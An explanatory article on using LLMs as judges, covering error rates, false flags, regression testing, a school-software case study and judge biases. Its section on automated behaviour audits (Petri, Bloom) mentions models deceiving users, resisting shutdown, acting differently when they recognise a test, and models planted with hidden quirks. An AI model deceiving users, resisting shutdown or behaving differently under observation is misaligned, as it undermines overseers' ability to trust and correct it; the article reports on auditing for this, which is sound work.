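# Using LLM judges to find problems in development and to measure final accuracy

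## What an LLM judge does, and why the purpose changes how good it must be

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text from another model (the evaluated model). A developer gives the judge an output and a description, in ordinary language, of a good output, and the judge returns a verdict. Developers adopted judges because the older ways of grading have limits. Qualified people grade well, but they are slow and expensive. A program that compares an answer with a fixed pattern costs almost nothing, but it works only where the right answer has a predictable form. A summary or a reply to an upset customer has no such form, and a judge can grade thousands of these overnight. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers now use the verdicts to compare models, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning (training that strengthens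 whatever behaviour scores well) and to filter machine-written training data.

A judge can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a judge that finds most of the faulty outputs in a set may still give a very inaccurate count of them.

### What goes in and what comes out

You et al. write the basic judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being evaluated, C is everything else the developer gives the judge, and ŷ is the verdict. The main part of C is usually a rubric, the written criteria that the judge applies. A rubric might cover grammar and clarity, factual accuracy, or something specific to the task, such as whether a summary mentions every drug in a patient's notes. C can also include a few graded examples and a reference answer known to be correct.

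*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides a judge's output into a result, an explanation and feedback. The result may be a pass or fail, a score on a scale, a category or a ranking. The explanation gives reasons for the result, and the feedback suggests how to improve the text.

A basic judge sees only x and C, so leaving evidence out of them can make a fault undetectable. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this effect with 193 verified runs of tasks in a simulated hospital records system, most of them by AI agents, and 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges graded the originals and copies separately. When the judges received only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty copies no more often. When they received the whole record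 of actions and system responses, they flagged faulty copies 75 percentage points more often than the correct originals. Some newer judges gather missing evidence themselves by running code, opening files or looking up a source, though You et al. found that the gains from this were uneven.

The rubric also limits what a judge's scores can show, because they don't separately measure faults that the rubric leaves out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. None of these headings covered the contents of the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and across 220 conversations, 114 of these notes described cart and confirmation defects. The judge scored 113 of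 the 114 under brand voice. The automated gate that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use the scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

So a judge's written reason can include a fault that its verdict doesn't reflect. Ghafouri also found this in a review of 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the explanation stated that a value the agent had reported contradicted the patient's record. A developer looking for faults can find some of these by reading the reasons, but one who only adds up the verdicts will miss them.

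### One output or two, with or without a reference answer

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) coined the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They described three forms, which developers still use and often combine. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it receives a reference solution along with the answer or answers it is judging.

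Pairwise comparison suits small differences, which a score out of ten may not show. It requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. It also shows only which answer the judge prefers, so a model can win nine comparisons in ten and still be wrong most of the time if its rivals are worse. A claim about accuracy therefore requires grading each answer on its own, but Zheng and colleagues expected these absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the developer changes the judge model. A developer also can't safely convert one kind of verdict into the other. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it compares the two directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

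A reference answer helps most where an output is either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, once in each order. In 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Asking it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6 in 20, though it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Failures fell to 3 in 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate session, without seeing the answers, and gave it that solution as a reference for grading. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the correct answer itself, and it is least likely to succeed in specialist subjects.

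In the 2023 study, six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. The best-known result is that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. This result made LLM judges respectable, and people still quote "over 80% agreement" as a general justification for using them.

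The number is now mainly of historical interest. It describes one 2023 model grading chatbots of that year, and it measures preference, which combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. It also varied with the difficulty of the comparison, from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. Judges have improved a good deal since, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes the stronger ones as still "less biased, not unbiased".

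### "Where does this model fail?" and "How often is it right?"

Developers use LLM judges while building a system to learn where it fails, so they can fix it. When they report on the finished system, they use judges to learn how often it is right. An invented example shows how much these two answers can differ.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The judge marks 90 of those 100 as faulty, along with 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs.

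| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Truly faulty | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

Four terms describe this judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly correct outputs that it passes, here 95%. Its *specificity* is the share of truly faulty outputs that it fails, here 90%. Each of the 495 correct outputs that it fails is a *false flag*. Its *flag precision* is the share of its flags that are real faults: 90 out of 585, or about 15%. (Authors differ on which way round the first two go. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them as here, while Ghafouri treats the fault as the thing to detect, so that "sensitivity" there means the share of faults caught.)

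This judge is useful for finding faults even though its flag precision is only 15%. People who read the 585 flagged outputs find 90 of the 100 faults. At two minutes an output, this takes them about 20 hours, while reading every output would take 333. They would find only about six faults by reading 585 outputs picked at random.

Used as a measurement, the same verdicts overstate the fault rate nearly sixfold. The judge failed 585 of 10,000 outputs, or 5.85%, but the true rate is 1%. Grading a million outputs would narrow the uncertainty around 5.85% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%. If the developer fixed every fault, the judge would still fail about 5% of the outputs, so a flawless system would score about 95%. If the judge were improved to catch all 100 faults while still wrongly flagging the same share of good outputs, it would be a better filter, but its measured fault rate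 would rise to 5.95%, slightly further from the truth.

The 495 false flags raise the count of faulty outputs, and the 10 missed faults lower it. When faults are rare, false flags far outnumber missed faults because there are so many more correct outputs to misjudge. With these error rates, the two would cancel only if a third of all outputs were faulty. Developers can't count on that, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accordingly treats the share of outputs a judge passes as an unbiased estimate of accuracy only when the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge's score needs a correction based on human labels (verdicts by qualified people) before it can be used as an accuracy figure.

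Real judges can perform much like the invented one. Qwen3 32B, one of the six in Ghafouri's hospital-records study, caught 89% of the planted errors and failed 5% of the correct runs. The test set held about twice as many faulty runs as correct ones, so most flags were right. Ghafouri also calculated that 63% of the strongest judge's flags would be real if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern in *Balanced Accuracy*. Sensitivity and specificity are each measured within one class of output, so they stay the same when the mix of correct and faulty outputs changes, whereas precision depends on the mix.

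Collot and colleagues' paper, written largely at Meta, also describes a case in which the choice between two judges depends on the purpose. The test set held 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false flags. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. A developer looking for violations would probably choose A, which finds 16 more of them for 64 extra false flags. For a developer who wanted to publish the raw violation rate, B would be closer. The true rate is 8.3%, and B gives 11.6% while A gives 19.6%, though neither estimate is accurate enough to publish. Collot and colleagues wanted to compare models with one another, and for that they prefer A.

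### The uses of a judge along the development cycle

At the prototype stage, almost any judge that finds faults faster than chance is useful, because a person checks what it flags. Small test sets are also enough. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large, visible effects. A false flag at this stage wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but a missed fault can do more harm, especially where nobody checks the answers that pass. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) proposes such an arrangement for answers to legal questions, in which the judge clears the answers it scores highly and lawyers review only the contentious or risky ones. The developer should then worry most about faults among the cleared answers, which correspond to the 10 in the table.

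In fine-tuning, the judge's verdict goes straight into training, usually without a person reading it first. Doctor-R1, a clinical agent that Ghafouri cites, learns from a judge's reward at every turn of a conversation. Training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, so a consistent mistake is more dangerous than scattered ones, which may partly cancel out over many examples.

Comparing two versions of a system requires a less accurate judge than measuring either one, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap then equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the judge in the example, that factor is 0.85, so the measured gap is 15% smaller than the true one and the better version still scores better. But suppose two versions each have a true fault rate of 1%, and the new one writes in a style that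 raises the judge's false flags from 5% of correct outputs to 7%. The judge then reports fault rates of 5.85% for the old version and 7.83% for the new one, and the developer rejects a harmless change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) concludes that more test items make such a biased answer "more precise rather than less biased". Human labels on a sample of outputs from both versions can reveal the bias.

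A release claim, such as "the system answers 97% of questions correctly", is the most demanding use of an LLM judge, because the people who rely on the number don't check the individual outputs. Yet *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as polling the judge several times. Even with accurate grading, the choice of test questions can make the claim misleading. OpenAI built some of its mental-health tests for ChatGPT around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test set is useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are.

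After release, developers monitor live traffic both to catch individual failures and to learn whether failures are becoming more common. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses one set of judges to check new products before launch, compare versions and monitor use. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues write in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) that real failures in a mature product are so rare that false flags on even 1% of outputs far outnumber them. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of conversations raises about 100 false flags for every real failure. Rarity also makes counts less reliable. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

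## Finding problems early in development

Early in development, failures are common but nobody has a full list of them. People usually read a sample of outputs, name the failures they find, and write a narrow pass-or-fail LLM judge for each one. The judges grade every output to find more examples of these failures, and people inspect the outputs they flag. The developer then changes the system and reruns it on the same items.

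### From the first reading to a tested fix

Developers have to read traces (full records of individual runs) before using a judge, because a judge checks for what its rubric describes. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) advises developers to read 30 to 50 traces themselves and write a note on each failure. A language model can then propose groups for the notes, but a person has to check them. For example, a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" into one group called "login issues", although a crash and a delay need different fixes. It might also file repeated complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, so that the developer never notices how many users find the product slow.

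Each failure on the list then gets its own judge, which answers one question, such as whether a tutoring program gave away the answer. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each aspect of quality rather than one judge for all of them, and suggests letting the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Anthropic prefers ordinary code where it can check the result, for instance by looking for a refund in a database. Two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good test item.

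The items should also include cases where the behaviour being tested would be wrong. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, it included questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored well.

After the judges grade the outputs, people read the flagged ones. Some flags are grading faults. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The number-matching fault was in rigid code, but reading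 the failures reveals a bad LLM judge in the same way.

People should also read some of the passed outputs, since reading only the flagged ones won't show what the judge missed. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small check of three narrow judges. For each judge, the researchers picked four flagged conversations, three passed ones and three borderline ones, and a person graded them without seeing the judge's verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on only seven of the ten, and the researchers concluded that the person had misread the rubric. They meant the check only to catch a badly miscalibrated judge, and ten cases are too few to do much more. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time would agree on all of ten random cases about one time in nine.

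The last step is to fix the system and run it again on the same items, so that a change in the score doesn't come from easier or harder questions. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, one success after a fix proves little. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only 42% of the time. Anthropic therefore runs several trials per item. Items that the system now handles reliably can move into a regression set, which developers rerun after every change and expect the system to pass almost every time. If the score on that set drops, something has probably broken.

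### When a biased judge can show that a version got worse

In a regression test, the judge's consistency matters more than its accuracy. For example, *Trace2World* (2026) compares six ways of building simulated apps for training AI agents, using an automated judge to decide whether each of 200 workflows behaved faithfully. When people graded the same workflows, their pass rates were 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the judge's for all six methods, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The judge made mistakes in both directions. For one method, people passed 12 workflows that the judge had failed and failed 7 that it had passed. These errors had little effect on the comparison because their net effect was similar for every method.

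As the previous section explained, a judge with the same error rates on two versions shrinks the gap between them but keeps its direction. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, adds a term for what happens when the error rates change:

measured change = J × true change + shift

Here J is the shrinking factor from the previous section (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), measured on the old version. The shift is the sum of two parts. The first is the change in the judge's sensitivity, multiplied by the new version's true accuracy. The second is the change in the share of faulty outputs that the judge passes, multiplied by the new version's true fault rate.

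Suppose a system's true accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and the judge from the previous section's example, with a J of 0.85, evaluates both versions. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the shift is zero and measured accuracy falls by 2.55 points. But suppose the new version also writes more persuasively, and the judge passes 30% of its faulty outputs, up from 10%. The shift is then 0.20 × 13%, or 2.6 points upward, so measured accuracy rises by 0.05 points, hiding the regression. The danger is greatest when the versions are close in accuracy, since a shift of that size would hardly matter if true accuracy had fallen by 30 points.

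Li measured such shifts with 35 public coding agents on 250 real software issues. Each agent had written a patch for each issue, and the software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. Three LLM judges graded the patches without seeing the test results. They were much too lenient, passing 40% to 66% of an average agent's failed patches. Their leniency also depended on the agent. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed only 2% of one agent's failed patches but 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

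These agents included 20 pairs of successive versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. Li detected a shift in the judge's errors in 32 of them. A simulated judge whose errors depended on the task but not on the version would show a shift in about 1% of comparisons. Release decisions based on the judges differed from those based on the tests in 11 cases. In eight, the judge's scores indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish, and in three they missed one that the tests did establish. One change to an agent's setup lowered its true success rate by 0.4 points, while two judges' scores showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6. None of the 20 newer versions did significantly worse on the tests, so these results don't show how often a judge would miss a real decline.

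Li also found a case in which a judge confidently chose the worse agent. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had handled simulated retail customers, and the final state of the shop's database showed whether each had succeeded. GPT-4o did 9 points worse by this measure, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored it 17.8 points better. The shop's policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The judge had instructions to check whether the agent had followed the policy, and it cited this rule in almost a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. A developer looking for faults might want to know about the habit, but one who used the judge's scores to decide which agent completed more tasks would have picked the wrong one.

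Judges are much more dependable when the differences are larger. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a judge ranked 25 configurations of customer-service agents, and its ranking closely matched their actual task success, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates were far apart, the judge preferred the worse one in fewer than 1% of pairs. When the rates were within 10 percentage points, it did so in 31% of pairs (uncertainty range about 12% to 50%). Bodhwani and colleagues also degraded one agent on purpose, for example by cutting the number of steps it could take, and the judge perfectly separated the broken configurations from the working ones. A judge can therefore catch serious regressions, but choosing between two good versions with similar success rates requires human labels or a direct check of the results.

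The judge also has to stay the same between runs. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real collapse in accuracy. Regrading a fixed set of old outputs reveals a change in the judge. Li points out that it can't reveal a shift caused by the new version's outputs, because the fixed set doesn't contain any.

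### How MagicSchool reduced its false flags

The MagicSchool study by Rohlfs and colleagues details what happens to this procedure once a product works well. It describes 21 judges in daily use, each of which looks for a single failure. Some look for serious failures, such as mishandling a student in crisis or stating a falsehood. Others look for excessive praise, shallow explanations or responses that break off in the middle. Each judge returns a pass or fail with a written reason, and analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the product. A separate system handles live moderation, so a failure these judges miss doesn't directly expose a student to harm.

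The analysts were receiving far more flags than they could use. Over six months, the judges had made 2.5 million evaluations and raised 140,000 flags. The team had a second LLM judge re-examine every flag, and it failed to confirm 94% of them. Most of the flags were therefore not reproducible, though the unconfirmed ones were not necessarily all false, since the second judge could also be wrong.

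The team made three changes. First, it ran most judges several times on the same output, up to five times, and flagged the output only if every run failed it. The runs stop once one returns a pass, so most outputs still need only about one call. Split decisions go into a separate record that analysts can consult. Second, the team chose a model for each judge. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.

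Third, the team softened the rubrics. Previously, any one item on a checklist was enough to fail a response. The new wording required, depending on the judge, that a failure be unambiguous, that it dominate the response, or that the response as a whole show it. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for containing three praising phrases close together, so it caught warm but useful feedback that praised a student's paragraph and then corrected it. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if the judge can quote the problem, the problem is obvious on a careful first reading, and flattery is the main substance of the response.

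To measure the effect, the team wrote 2,482 difficult prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them. All 21 judges graded the answers before and after the changes, and the team then determined which flags were real.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Flag precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False flags fell by 99%, and about half of the remaining flags now point to real faults. The judges also found more real faults than before, perhaps partly because the team had strengthened the wording of nine rubrics to catch priority failures. Thirty of the 43 real faults were malformed or cut-off responses, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the judges find subtler problems. The judge for shallow explanations improved the most, going from flagging 55% of the answers to 0.12%.

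The before and after figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the team used fixed rules and human review to sort the 4,002 original flags but checked all 88 later ones by hand. It also tuned the judges on the prompts it used to report the results, so precision on new material could be lower. The team didn't test the three changes separately. In an early trial with three of the judges, using three runs instead of one cut flags by about 40%, but five of the final judges improved even though they ran only once. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes caused most of the improvement.

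### What a set of worst failures can show

A judge that never flagged anything would have no false flags, so the team also needed evidence that the judges still caught real failures after being changed to flag less often. It built a set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. Language models produced most of the faulty responses on request. Staff wrote the most sensitive ones largely by hand, because commercial models refused to produce realistic examples. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in the middle of an essay, and the response comments only on the essay. Individual judges caught between 73% and 100% of their cases before the changes, and all 21 judges caught all of their cases afterwards.

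Such a set can show that a rubric has become too lenient. One proposed version of the student-safety rubric passed a response that ignored a student's distress and answered only the academic question, so the team rejected it. Real examples of such failures are too rare for this purpose. The team had earlier tested random samples of live conversations and found almost no true failures.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, though. For the four most serious categories, including student safety, the team deployed a judge only if it caught every case, so every deployed judge in those categories had to score 100%. The team also dropped any case that people considered borderline or on which people and LLM judges disagreed, which left the cases that judges were most likely to catch. Some of the sets are also small. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 cases could still have a true catch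 rate as low as 73.5% on cases of the same kind, and one that catches 79 out of 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%.

The set therefore can't show what share of real failures the judges find, least of all among moderate ones. Requiring unanimity also makes the panel miss more failures, especially subtle ones. If a judge's five runs were independent, the panel would flag 95% of blatant faults that each run had a 99% chance of catching, but only 17% of subtler faults that each run had a 70% chance of catching. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses because their flags guide product decisions, and say that the same rule would be wrong for live moderation.

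### Failures that nobody wrote into the rubric

A narrow judge can miss any failure that nobody thought to describe, like the ordering chatbot's cart errors in the previous section. MagicSchool tried to cover this gap with five broad judges, which read long and varied sets of instructions and checked whether a response had violated any that applied. Even after the team improved them, these judges flagged between 2% and 21% of the test answers, compared with a median of 0.04% for the narrow judges, and four of the five still missed some of the severe failures. The team has not put the improved versions into use. It now thinks it would do better to decide which instructions matter most and write a narrow judge for each.

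People therefore have to find new kinds of failure. MagicSchool relies on user reports for this, and its analysts investigate each report. Anthropic also recommends user feedback for finding problems that developers didn't anticipate, but warns that it is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Developers can partly make up for this by continuing to read transcripts each week. When they find a new kind of failure, they repeat the procedure from the start and create a separate judge for it.

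### Errors that only the source material reveals

Judges also miss faults when they lack the evidence, as in the hospital-records study in the previous section. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether a stronger judge can make up for missing evidence by giving several judges the same outputs with and without the source. In one example, the question was how much it usually costs to build another storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage gave a price range per square foot. The reply was cautious and well written, and nothing in its wording could have revealed the mistake.

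Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Supplying the document raised scores by about 0.2, while changing the judge changed them by only about 0.02, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger model may have learned more about the world, but it still needs the passage to check a claim against it. On summaries of long documents, however, supplying the document raised scores only from 0.689 to 0.700.

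A judge that lacks relevant material can flag correct text as well as miss faults. On sentences from news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones and found slightly fewer errors. Some of the study's other results depend on the rule for deciding whether a judge has identified the right error. In one test, providing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a lenient rule, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a strict one. The balanced accuracies for the 1,100 claims don't depend on such a rule, because the judge only had to label each claim as supported or unsupported.

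The experiments also show that extra material can make a judge worse. When given a good human-written summary alongside the news article, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. An accurate summary can mention different facts from the human-written one, and the judge apparently treated these differences as errors. On questions with a single correct answer, however, adding the reference answer improved the judge's verdicts. A developer who wants to catch unsupported statements in summaries should therefore supply the source document without a human-written summary. The judge doesn't always need the whole document. In one test, with only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised a few more false flags.

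Acting on feedback from a judge that lacks the request or its requirements can make a system worse. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer requests with requirements that a program could check, then revise their answers using a judge's report. The answers initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that had not received the request. They met 87% when the models were told to revise without a report, and 90% when the models received an exact list of the failed requirements. The feedback did nearly as much harm in a follow-up test that hid only the requirements from the judge. That test is closer to practice, since few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but many judges don't receive the system's standing instructions.

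Comparing a judge's ratings with people's ratings won't reveal that the judge lacks material it needs if the people lack it too. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 customer-service conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed to complete the customer's task. This was almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample, so the ratings contained almost no information about success. LLM judges reproduced these satisfaction ratings closely and so would have looked well validated. A judge that received the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls did better. On a larger set in which 40% of conversations had failed, only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

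### Automated behaviour audits

Developers of large models also want to find failures that may rarely appear in ordinary use, such as deceiving a user or resisting shutdown. Some now automate the test conversations as well as the grading. Anthropic released a tool called Petri to do this in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to investigate. An "auditor" model then holds a conversation of several turns with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the surroundings. LLM judges score each transcript on a range of safety concerns and, according to Anthropic, pass the most worrying transcripts to people for review. In a pilot, Anthropic applied 111 such descriptions to 14 models. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added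 measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

Petri explores widely to discover what a model might do. Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. It then writes scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour. Next, a model acts out each scenario with the system under test, playing the user and supplying the results of any tools. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

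Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and people put the transcripts in the same order. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale, where agreement matters most for a score that only counts transcripts above a threshold. However, the team had refined its instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so the comparison probably favours them. There were also only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to show that the judge is reliable on any particular one.

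In a second check, the team created models with known faults by giving ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly, then compared each one with the same model without the instructions. Bloom detected a clear difference for nine of the ten. The exception was the model told to promote itself. The team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

These checks support using Bloom to find a behaviour and to compare models under the same settings. Its score doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, because the tool writes scenarios to provoke that behaviour. The score also depends on the model that acts out the scenarios. For one deliberately added quirk, an increasingly peppy tone, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about 6 points on the ten-point scale with most of the models in that role, but by only 1 point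 with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the full settings alongside any Bloom result.

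## Systematic errors in judges and what reduces them

Some of an LLM judge's mistakes are random, and a second run on the same output may correct them. Others are systematic. For example, a judge may favour an answer because it is long, comes first in the prompt or resembles the judge's own writing. An error of the same size for every model doesn't change their ranking, but one that varies between models can.

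### Why rerunning a judge doesn't remove bias

Suppose a judge's scores for a system are 5 points too high on average and vary randomly by about 10 points from run to run. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random variation to about 1 point, but the average is still 5 points too high. MagicSchool's rule of flagging an output only after several failed runs has the same limit. It removes flags that appear only occasionally, but not those that a judge wrongly raises every time.

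A judge can be very consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias of the 21, even though it almost always repeated its own verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

Rerunning one judge also doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that three judges' scores for the same output varied two to four times as much as one judge's scores over ten runs. On faithfulness to the source, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823.

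### Order of presentation

To test for order bias, a developer shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, the order must have decided at least one of the verdicts.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, but for only 7% when it came after them.

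The same model's position bias can change direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs of summaries, and in 273 of these it chose the one in second position both times.

Some recent judges have little order bias on ordinary chat answers. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss order effects that cancel out, as when a judge is swayed towards the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

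Order bias does the most harm when a developer compares two versions directly. Suppose the new version is better in 60% of comparisons, but order alone decides 40% of the verdicts. If the new version always appears in the favoured position, it will win 76% of comparisons. If the developer uses both orders equally, it will win 56%, so the better version still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin than it should.

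The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, but this loses information when one answer was clearly better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older open model families reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order was swapped, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent reversals by letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it analyse the summaries in writing before choosing. In a version of the test that judged four qualities separately, the two changes together cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. For GPT-4o mini in one layout, disagreement fell from 82% to 36% with both changes, while either change alone left it above 60%. However, the judges often avoided disagreement by answering "Equal" in both orders, which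 they did for 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named a consistent winner for only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show whether these verdicts were more accurate.

Issue-spotting and accuracy measurement usually involve grading one output at a time, which avoids this problem. But the prompt still has to list the possible scores in some order, and that order can also affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes how to correct for this by rotating the list over several runs so that each score appears equally often in every position.

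### Length and style

In the Guardian study, the judges initially picked the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove the judges were biased, since a longer summary can contain more useful information.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence by lengthening answers already known to be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose the wrong answer in 25% of the original pairs. This rose to 59% when the wrong answers were about twice as long, and returned to 25% when the researchers cut them back to roughly their original length.

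Newer judges may be less susceptible to length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for their summaries. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other rubrics, so developers have to measure the effect on their own task.

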